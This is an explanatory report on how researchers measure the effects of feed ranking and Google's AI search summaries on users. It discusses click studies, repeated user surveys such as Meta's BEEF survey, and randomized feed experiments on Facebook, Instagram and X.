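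The researcher also needs to know what the system could have shown. On a feed, this might be every recent post from the accounts a person follows. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter did something similar by collecting a chronological feed alongside the ranked one. On a search engine, the query helps show what the options were, so it mattered that Robertson and colleagues recorded people's searches.

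Even then, the person in the last row may follow mostly one side because the platform recommended those accounts two years ago. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the viewing histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' YouTube audit. Separating choice from the effects of earlier ranking requires a record of how the person came to follow each account, or an experiment that changes the recommendations at random.

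### AI summaries and visits to websites

The same problem arises with AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows on some results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They belonged to a survey panel recruited from a sample of postal addresses and had agreed to install tracking software. Of their 68,879 distinct searches, 18 per cent produced a summary.

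| What happened next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures do not show how much the summaries reduced clicks, because Google chooses which searches get one and, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), does not publish its criteria. Summaries appeared for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how tall Mount Everest is may stop after reading the answer, whether or not it appears in a summary, whereas someone who types the name of their bank wants to visit its website. Searches with summaries could therefore have led to fewer clicks even if Google had hidden every summary.

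In a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) addressed part of this problem with a statistical model that accounts for the length and form of each query and for each person's general tendency to click. Someone one standard deviation above average in that tendency had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. After these adjustments, for short queries, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. But length and form don't show whether a query has a one-word answer, as "capital of Peru" does and "history of Peru" doesn't. Chapekis and colleagues say their data cannot support causal claims.

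Pew also had no copies of the pages people saw. It received the addresses they visited, so a scraping service repeated the searches in April. Some people may have seen a summary that was gone by then, or seen none where the April page had one. If someone clicked on a result that the April page no longer listed, Pew would have counted them as leaving Google for another site. This may partly explain why its click rates are so low.

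*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) has since supplied the missing comparison with an experiment on 1,065 American Chrome users. The researchers randomly assigned 374 of them to use an extension that hid Google's AI summaries for two weeks, while another 396 saw Google as usual. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 when it was hidden. They made no such click on 72 per cent of these searches, compared with 54 per cent when the summary was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no summary, which suggests that the extension had no other important effect.

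The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 38 per cent, or 39.8 per cent in Agarwal and Sen's later analysis. Pew's raw figures show a 47 per cent difference between searches with and without summaries. That is fairly close to the experimental result, but nobody could have known this without the experiment. The studies differ in date, sample and definition of a click, so their results may be close partly by chance.

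### Why lost clicks matter to a community

A person who gets a correct answer from an AI summary without clicking loses nothing that day. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose summaries were hidden found searching just as easy and rated the results just as highly as people who saw them. A visit can bring a website advertising income, a subscription or a returning reader. Wikipedia also needs some readers to become editors and donors, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) finds that the summaries reduced Wikipedia's traffic.

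Visits per search are a reasonable early indicator for a community that wants reliable sources to survive. A fall in visits could eventually lead a local newspaper to close or a reference site to stop updating its pages, which would leave later summaries with less to draw on. Visits are only a proxy, because a publisher could replace the lost income through licensing, and one that relies on misleading headlines may deserve to lose readers.

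Whether publishers stay in Google's summaries is a poor guide to whether the summaries harm them. Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to leave the summaries without losing its place in ordinary search. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, looked at 14,871 sites that had already blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A week after the change, Google's summaries still cited more than 99.5 per cent of them, and Liu found no sign of later departures by mid-November. But a site that leaves loses its remaining clicks from the summaries and its place in them to a competitor, so each site may stay even if all would be better off without the summaries.

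### What years of recording could reveal

The total loss of visits depends on how often summaries appear and how much each one reduces clicks. Suppose every search would otherwise lead to the same number of clicks. If summaries appear on 18 per cent of searches, Pew's figure for March 2025, and reduce clicks on those searches by 38 per cent, they remove about 7 per cent of all clicks. If they appear on 42 per cent, the share in Agarwal and Sen's experiment in early 2026, the same reduction removes about 16 per cent. The total loss would have more than doubled even if people responded to summaries in the same way. This growth would not show up in a single study, and comparing two studies with different samples can only suggest it.

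Following the same people also separates changes in behaviour from changes in who uses a system. Suppose hostile posts make up 10 per cent of what a platform's users see in one year and 13 per cent two years later. Everyone's feed may have become more hostile, or half the users may be newcomers whose feeds contain 16 per cent, while the feeds of those who stayed are still at 10. Two surveys of fresh samples could give the same averages in both cases, but a panel that also recruits newcomers would distinguish them.

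A panel that is already running when an unexpected change occurs has records from before the change. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records from 45,386 American households, from October 2024 to July 2025, to study what happened as they gained access to ChatGPT's search feature. The analysis includes only households with at least four page visits in every month, which makes the months comparable but leaves out households that stopped browsing on a computer, perhaps because they had moved to a phone. Long panels have to track such departures and recruit replacements. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes that keeping a panel representative is hard even when its operator designed recruitment to do so.

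Stored pages also ease the Dagstuhl group's dilemma over whether to keep measures fixed or ask new questions. If a panel has kept the HTML, researchers can apply a better definition of hostility to pages from five years ago and recalculate the whole time series.

The GESIS panel comes close to the record that the Dagstuhl group found missing. It has run for more than two years with over 1,000 people and links the pages they saw to their survey answers, though only for computer browsers. With such data, researchers can check whether exposure changed before attitudes did. That order doesn't prove that exposure changed the attitudes, since someone whose views are shifting may seek out different material before a survey picks up the shift. Precise dates can help. If feeds become more partisan within a week, while the accounts people follow and what those accounts post stay the same, a change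 in the ranking is a much more likely explanation than a change in taste.

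## Repeated surveys of users

A browsing record can show that someone watched short videos until two in the morning, but not whether they regretted it. Logs don't reliably show regret, distress or the feeling of having been misled, so researchers have to ask users about them. Software that detects harassment can only partly replace asking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether a remark hurts depends partly on who made it and on what else is happening in the reader's life.

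Survey answers can also be misleading. Users can report only the false information they notice, so a campaign that taught them to spot it could raise the reported figure even as false information became rarer. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that placebo controls, which don't change the recommendations, can increase users' satisfaction.

### Wording and recall

Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, most of them from large platforms, often got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger people in general. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between, which helps to distinguish satisfied users from delighted ones.

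Asking users about a whole service can give a very different impression from asking about specific events. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* cites, as evidence against a crisis, the finding in Pew Research Center's *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) that only 3 per cent of teenagers on each platform called their experience mostly negative. But a teenager can find Instagram mostly positive and still have received a sexual image from a stranger last week. Results also depend on who answers. Among teenage TikTok users, 28 per cent said they spent too much time there, while 44 per cent of parents said so of their children.

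The recall period also affects the figures. Suppose 10 per cent of users have a bad experience in any given week. Over four weeks, the share is 34 per cent if the users affected each week are random, but still 10 per cent if they are always the same people. Converting a seven-day figure into a four-week one therefore requires knowing how often the same people are affected. Longer recall periods capture more rare events, but people forget some events and misdate others.

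### Who is still answering

A repeated survey can follow the same people or draw a fresh sample each time. Following the same people shows who changed, but some drop out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people report harm in the first wave, and everyone's experience then stays the same. If 60 per cent of those 100 and 80 per cent of the others answer the second wave, the reported rate falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent.

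Repeated surveys can lose many of their participants. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third, over about six months. They found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed, and no group in their experiment lost more people than another. This makes it less likely that the losses biased comparisons between the groups, but people who leave may still differ in ways that nobody measured.

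Weighting can correct for known differences, but it reduces precision. The survey organisation NORC expresses this loss as a *design effect*, the variance of the survey's estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. In the earlier example, where each person over 65 got a weight of 2, the design effect is about 1.11, so the survey needs about 11 per cent more people for the same precision. Weights should follow the same rules in every wave, because a new weighting scheme can create a trend by itself.

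### The Neely Social Media Index

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California asks American adults the same questions about many platforms and publishes the results. Its *Social Media Index* (2023) reports a sample of 1,965 for the first wave, which ran from March to May 2023. The participants belong to the Understanding America Study, a standing panel designed to represent the country.

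Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* reports on six survey waves, the last of which ended in January 2025. People answered four questions about each service they used, covering the previous 28 days. The table shows changes from the first wave to the sixth.

| Experience in the past 28 days | Sixth wave | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|
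| Something affected the user negatively | Highest on X and Facebook, lowest on Pinterest | A fall on Nextdoor |
| Content the user considers bad for the world | X 33%, Facebook 25%; lowest on Discord and Pinterest | None |
| Learning something useful or important | YouTube 50.9%, with Reddit in a statistical tie | Rises on Reddit (19.6 points), X (9.1), Pinterest (6.9), email and text messaging |
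| A meaningful connection with others | Over half on WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging | Rises on WhatsApp (11.6 points), FaceTime (6.7), Snapchat (6.2), Instagram and text messaging (4.5 each) |

Sixteen services and four questions give 64 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. Motyl found roughly eleven, all of them improvements, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. However, the timing of the last wave complicates the comparison. It covered the 2024 presidential election, when people may have gone to X for political news, and the holidays, when they may have been in closer touch with friends and family.

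The figures also leave out people who have quit a platform, and X lost more than a quarter of its American monthly users over the period. If 33 of 100 users report bad content and 25 users then leave, including 15 of those 33, the rate among the remaining users falls to 24 per cent without any improvement in the feed. X's rate did not fall, so the feed may have got worse for those who stayed. Comparing the same people's answers over time would help settle whether it did, and Motyl says such analyses are under way.

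Comparing only the first and last waves can hide a reversal. *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that, in the first year, reports of content users considered bad for the world fell from March to October 2023 and then rose. Overall figures can also hide differences between groups. The Psychology of Technology Institute reports that the overall rate of meaningful connections looked stable over 15 months but fell significantly among less educated people.

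Researchers have since asked the same questions in Poland, partly to provide a baseline for judging the EU's Digital Services Act (Integrity Institute, *How Do Polish Adults Use and Experience Social Media?*). In January 2026 the Neely Center announced a five-year, $4 million grant that will help pay for its indices. It also announced a partnership with Stanford and New York University to measure effects on young people (*Neely Ethics and Tech Update*).

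### How many people to ask

Suppose a community wants to know whether the share of users reporting harm has fallen from 10 to 9 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of declaring a change when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With a fresh sample each time, the number of people needed in each wave is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

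The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.09, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1719 ÷ 0.0001, or about 13,500 people. A design effect of 1.11 raises this to 15,000. Asking the same people twice reduces the number needed, because much of the variation between individuals cancels out. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.5, about 6,750 people are enough, provided they all answer both times.

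A sample of 1,965 people, the size of the Neely index's, could reliably detect a fall from 10 to about 7.5 per cent across all participants. Figures for a single platform are much less precise. For example, the share of Nextdoor users who learned something useful rose by 7.9 points, but the margin of error was 8.1 points. The cumulative-sum alarm needs fewer answers in each wave because it adds up evidence over time.

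Small groups need separate samples. If a group makes up 5 per cent of users, a general survey of 13,500 includes about 675 of its members, enough to detect a fall from 10 to about 6 per cent. Detecting a one-point fall in that group would take a general survey of 270,000 people, or a separate sample of 13,500 group members.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*. Over four weeks, 29.1 per cent of girls felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts or messages, compared with 15.5 per cent of boys. A gap that wide is clear even in a small sample. But if 10 per cent of teenagers reported a particular harm one year, a second survey of the same size could reliably detect a fall only if the rate roughly halved.

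### Meta's survey of bad experiences

Platforms can survey far more people. In the summer of 2021, Meta asked almost 240,000 Instagram users about bad experiences, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), covered 22 problems, including some that didn't break the company's rules, such as feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts. An older Meta survey, TRIPS, concentrated on experiences that did break the rules.

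Meta's report on the survey, which became a court exhibit in January 2024, describes its design. Each person answered questions about five problems chosen at random from the 22. For each problem, they could answer that it had occurred in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. If any had occurred in the last seven days, the survey selected one, and the person answered follow-up questions about it, such as where on Instagram it happened. Meta then linked the answers to logs of each person's use.

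Of the respondents, 51.6 per cent had experienced at least one of the five problems the survey covered in the past week. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4 per cent of girls and 14.6 per cent of boys had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, and 8.6 per cent of girls and 14.4 per cent of boys had been bullied. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026) reports that 19 per cent of the same age group had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see.

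Even this survey was too small for some groups. It included only nine established creators, so Meta had to combine them with less prominent ones. Age was the last question, and a third of respondents stopped before reaching it, so the figures by age cover only the other two-thirds.

BEEF also had a comparison group of users who had not received changes that Instagram's community teams introduced in the first half of 2021. Users who had received the changes reported less violent content and less trouble posting, but more concern about how Instagram used their data. The comparison tests all the changes together, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. Many of the harms also reached people through routes other than ranking. For example, 68.6 per cent of those who had received unwanted sexual advances said it happened in private messages.

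Meta planned to repeat the survey every six months, starting in December 2021. The figures above come from the first round, so they do not show change over time. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 13.5 per cent of teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online. But that survey asked Americans up to the age of 17 about four weeks on many platforms, whereas BEEF asked Instagram users worldwide about one week. The difference between the two surveys' figures therefore does not show whether Instagram improved.

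### What the trials added

BEEF became public because American states sued Meta over harm to children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, had already described the survey to reporters. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), he says the survey met resistance from managers whose careers depended on reducing *prevalence*, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. A Meta spokesman called it "absurd" to suggest that the survey and prevalence approaches conflicted, and said the company acted on both.

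The difference came up again at New Mexico's trial against Meta in early 2026. *Meta says harmful content rare on Instagram* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports a Meta data scientist's testimony that banned content makes up 0.35 per cent of what teenagers see on Instagram. This is compatible with much higher survey figures. If such content were spread evenly, a teenager who saw only 60 items in a week would have a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one banned item, and most teenagers who use Instagram regularly see far more than 60. The survey also counts images that a teenager found unwelcome but that broke no rule. A community that cares about people's experiences therefore needs survey figures as well as the prevalence of banned content.

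Meta objects to the survey's method and its age. In a March 2025 deposition that became public in February 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" and said that the company does not generally share their results. A spokesman stressed that the survey dated from 2021. Mosseri's criticism is partly valid for the absolute levels, since BEEF did not, for instance, define an unwanted sexual advance. It is a much weaker objection to the comparison between users with and without the changes, because both groups answered the same vague question. The survey is old, but Meta is better placed than anyone to supply newer figures.

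Much of the courtroom argument was about what Meta had told the public. The state's lawyer said Meta knew that young people had lost control of their use but had failed to disclose this (Fortune, 2026). Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026).

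In August 2026 Béjar testified for a group of states at another trial, in Oakland. He said that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, 2026) and that the company's culture made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed well-being and safety (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). His testimony is one critic's account of how Meta used its research, and it does not change what the survey measured.

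### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Companies also rank content by predicted survey answers, because they can ask about only a tiny fraction of what people see. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes this method for short videos on Facebook. Each day, Meta asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds, then converts them to yes or no. A small model learns to predict the yes-or-no answer from the main system's existing predictions, such as the probability of a like, and from other features of the user and the video. The ranking system then promotes videos that are likely to get a yes and demotes those that are unlikely to.

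When Meta's previous rule of thumb for guessing people's interests classed a video as a good match, users agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for Meta's new model. In a test of the new model on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, give the ranking rule for a similar system at Meta. They asked 63,708 people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their model predicts the probability *p* of a favourable answer and adjusts each video's score:

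| Predicted probability | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| *p* above 0.76 | + α |
| *p* from 0.38 to 0.76 | None |
| *p* below 0.38 | − β × (0.38 − *p*) |

The constants α and β set the strength of the adjustment. If β were 0.5, a video with a *p* of 0.20 would lose 0.09. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80 per cent of predictions above it would be right, but accepted 60 per cent for predictions below the lower one. Up to two in five demoted videos may therefore be ones the user would have welcomed.

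In a 14-day test, reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36 per cent and sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-run value to users. The survey question is a bigger problem for anyone interested in community goals, because asking users how likely they are to return may measure what the company wants rather than whether the ranking serves them. People who open an app compulsively could truthfully say that they are very likely to return, so the system might show them more of what they regret.

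Once a ranking uses the answers to a question, that question becomes a weaker check on the ranking. A monitor should keep some questions out of the training data and fix their wording in advance. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion.

### What companies report about retention and quality

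Cunningham and colleagues' paper grew out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers. One said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Even so, several platforms said that at least one such model was associated with long-term *retention* (users continuing to return). Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, but the Meta tests have since provided some for the short term.

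There is better evidence that demoting low-quality content can increase use of a platform over time. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality measures from the ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time fell by 0.5 per cent within three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. If either company had stopped its test after a few weeks, it would have wrongly concluded that demoting such content was against its commercial interest.

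Ranking changes affect specific experiences more readily than general attitudes. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question in ranking political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent in a 15-day test. Effects on broad measures such as well-being and polarization are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an experiment needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and 160,000 to detect an effect of 0.01. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these results do not prove that platforms have no broad effects, partly because the experiments miss changes in what publishers produce.

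The choice of indicator can also hide a success. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, according to users, but no less common. A survey that only counted incidents would have missed this improvement.

### From a trend to a cause

If reports of harm on a platform rise from 10 to 13 per cent, the cause could be the ranking, an election, a new messaging feature or greater awareness of the problem. In notes on an earlier leaked study of teenagers, Facebook pointed out that a survey of Instagram users alone cannot show how they differ from teenagers who don't use it. Motyl suggests that pressure from advertisers and regulators helped improve the Neely results, but says the survey cannot isolate the causes.

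Linking survey answers to logs of what people saw helps narrow down why the answers changed. BEEF's logs included how often each person had seen posts that Meta's software associated with harmful social comparison. If more people feel worse about themselves but see no more of these posts, something else may be the cause, or the software may be missing the relevant posts. If both increase, ranking becomes a more plausible cause, although unhappy people may also seek out such posts.

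Following the same people over time helps with part of this problem. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a study in Manchester that compared each child's social media use with that child's own usual level. If heavy users were more anxious to begin with, this comparison avoids mistaking that difference for an effect of social media. It cannot rule out that an event, such as trouble at school, made a child both more anxious and more likely to go online.

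Random assignment largely cancels out the effects of such events. Suppose reports of harm rise from 10 to 12 per cent in a holdback group, which keeps the old ranking, and from 10 to 13 per cent among everyone else. The new ranking then accounts for about one point of the rise, assuming the groups don't affect each other. Distinguishing 12 from 13 per cent takes about 17,000 people in each group. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues combined random assignment with repeated surveys and a record of 196 million items in participants' feeds, and found that the new rankings slightly worsened people's reported experiences. With all three, researchers can check whether a ranking changed what people saw as well as how they felt about it.

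## Experiments that switch an existing ranking on or off

The most direct way to measure a ranking's effect on people is to switch it on or off for users chosen at random and compare the two groups later. Platforms can do this at any time, but outsiders need either a platform's cooperation or a setting that users can change. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta made large changes to people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found almost no effect on political attitudes. In 2023, an independent team used X's own feed settings and found that attitudes changed when people switched the algorithm on, but not when they switched it off. If this asymmetry is real, the 2020 results are weaker evidence that feeds are harmless than they first appeared.

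### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The academics chose the research questions and had the final say over what they published. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The company paid for the research but did not pay the academics. The computer scientist Andrew Lensen, quoted in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, pointed out that the academics still had to trust Meta to supply the data faithfully.

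Three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with people who had agreed to take part. One replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, and another removed reshared posts. The third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), ranked everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics lower, including posts unrelated to politics.

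| Change to the feed | Participants | What people then saw on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 15% more political content, 69% more from untrustworthy sources, 43% less uncivil content |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less than half as much political news, 31% less from untrustworthy sources |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of the feed, opposing ones up from 20.7% to 27.9% |

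People also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms when their feeds were chronological. Yet none of the experiments detectably changed *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight kinds of attitude, including belief in false claims, and ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant.

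The one clear effect of removing reshared posts was that people knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led that experiment and the one on chronological feeds, explained that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the studies showed little evidence that social media causes harmful polarization. The project's academic leaders, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, concluded more narrowly that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's attitudes, and said they did not know why. Nyhan and colleagues warned that their design could not capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. They also warned that reducing like-minded posts might not lower polarization as much as increasing them would raise it. They tested a reduction partly for ethical reasons.

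### How small an effect the experiments could have missed

Cunningham (2023) compared the experiments' precision with the trend people hoped they would explain. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, which is only about 0.003 every six weeks if spread evenly. The experiments measured effects after roughly six weeks on average, and could detect effects as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. They would therefore have missed a rise at that pace even if Facebook's feed had been wholly responsible for it. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting an effect that small would take well over a million people in each group.

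The experiments also changed participants' feeds but not those of their friends and family, so they missed most of the effects that spread from person to person. Allowing for this and other differences, Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. At 20 times, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would become 0.6, more than half of the long-run rise.

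Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media was the main cause. Polarization had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most in the groups least likely to be online. Other countries show no consistent rise. These observations are better evidence about the national trend than the experiments are, because they cover decades and whole populations.

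### The emergency changes

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory material. The experiment on chronological feeds compared them with Facebook's usual ranking, which these measures changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published paper did not report this. Using a separate Meta dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

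The public knows little about most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure demoted posts that software rated as likely hate speech or incitement, in proportion to that likelihood, so a post rated 60 per cent likely had its distribution cut by 60 per cent. Facebook withdrew this measure in early December and brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants on the "usual" ranking therefore had at least three versions of it in three months.

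Suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent from 3 November onwards, covering 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. By a rough calculation, without the measures the chronological feed would have contained about 46 per cent more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, instead of 69 per cent more. On these assumptions, the measures account for about a third of the difference. Bagchi and colleagues urge caution about their own figure because they define untrustworthy sources differently from the original study and because a surge of election misinformation may have affected the trend.

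The null results on attitudes are harder to correct. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, leaving it would have had a smaller effect than at another time. Nyhan and colleagues' comparison is less affected by this problem because both groups stayed on the ranked feed, but it also covers an unusual few months.

According to Jackson, the researchers behind the criticised study stood by their process and results, and said they had described their findings more cautiously than Meta had. Their paper also acknowledged that a different ranking might have produced different results. This general caveat is fair, but readers could not apply it to this case without knowing that the ranking had changed. The journal *Science*, which had published the study, said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have swayed the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal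 report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the constant changes to platforms are a reason to put less trust in one-off online field experiments in general.

### Two experiments in one on X

In 2023, X let users choose between "Following", a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and "For you", an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without X's involvement. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they already used, and assigned them at random to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying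 on the assigned feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed that survey.

About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, X's default. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on and others switched it off, and each group had a comparison group that kept its original feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
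|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score, 0–100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It also moved the other two measures significantly. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile of the original distribution.

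Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these measures, and the index moved by only 0.02. Neither switch affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, which moved by less than 0.01 in both cases. People's views on particular issues changed without any detectable change in their party support or their feelings about the other party. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to test this reliably.

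### People who ignored their instructions or left

These are *intention-to-treat* estimates, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it. This preserves the random assignment. Suppose some people assigned to the algorithmic feed dislike its conservative posts and switch back. If the researchers dropped them from the analysis, those who remained would be more receptive to conservative posts than the comparison group, and the feed might seem to have changed their views even if it had not.

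The drawback is that participants who don't use their assigned feed pull the estimate towards zero. In the second survey, 85.4 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, 89.2 per cent were on the assigned feed. If 85 per cent of each group complied and the rest always used the other feed, the algorithm would have reached 85 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other. Dividing the estimate of 0.12 by that 70-point gap gives an effect of about 0.17 for people who follow instructions. Gauthier and colleagues calculated effects for such people with a related method and describe the results as very similar to the intention-to-treat estimates.

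Some people dropped out of the study, which is called *attrition*. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 17.8 per cent did not complete the second. The article's reporting summary gives an attrition rate of 21.8 per cent, perhaps because it also counts people who were assigned a feed but never finished the first survey. The rate was almost the same for both assigned feeds. It was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7 per cent) than among those who did not (20.9 per cent).

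Gauthier and colleagues used *Lee bounds* to test whether this gap could explain their results. The method removes the surplus people from the group that kept more of its members, first those with the highest answers and then, in a separate calculation, those with the lowest. This gives the lowest and highest plausible effects after accounting for uneven dropout. They concluded that dropout did not explain the results.

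### Why switching off might change so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm leads people to follow accounts that they keep following after it is switched off. Suppose someone joins X and follows accounts whose posts are 10 per cent political activism. The algorithm leads them to follow more activists, and a year later activist posts make up 30 per cent of their chronological feed and 33 per cent of their algorithmic one. An experiment that then switches the algorithm off would measure only the 3-point difference between the two feeds, because the rise from 10 to 30 per cent happened before it began.

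To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers used the browser extension to collect the first 100 posts each volunteer would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32 to 33 per cent. Political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent, and news organisations' share fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent.

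People who switched the algorithm on also ended up following more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those who switched it off showed no significant change in whom they followed. The analysis also compared the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the experiment, whether or not they were using them. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who had not. Because chronological feeds are not ranked by the algorithm, this difference must have come from the accounts people followed. However, only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had started on the algorithmic feed.

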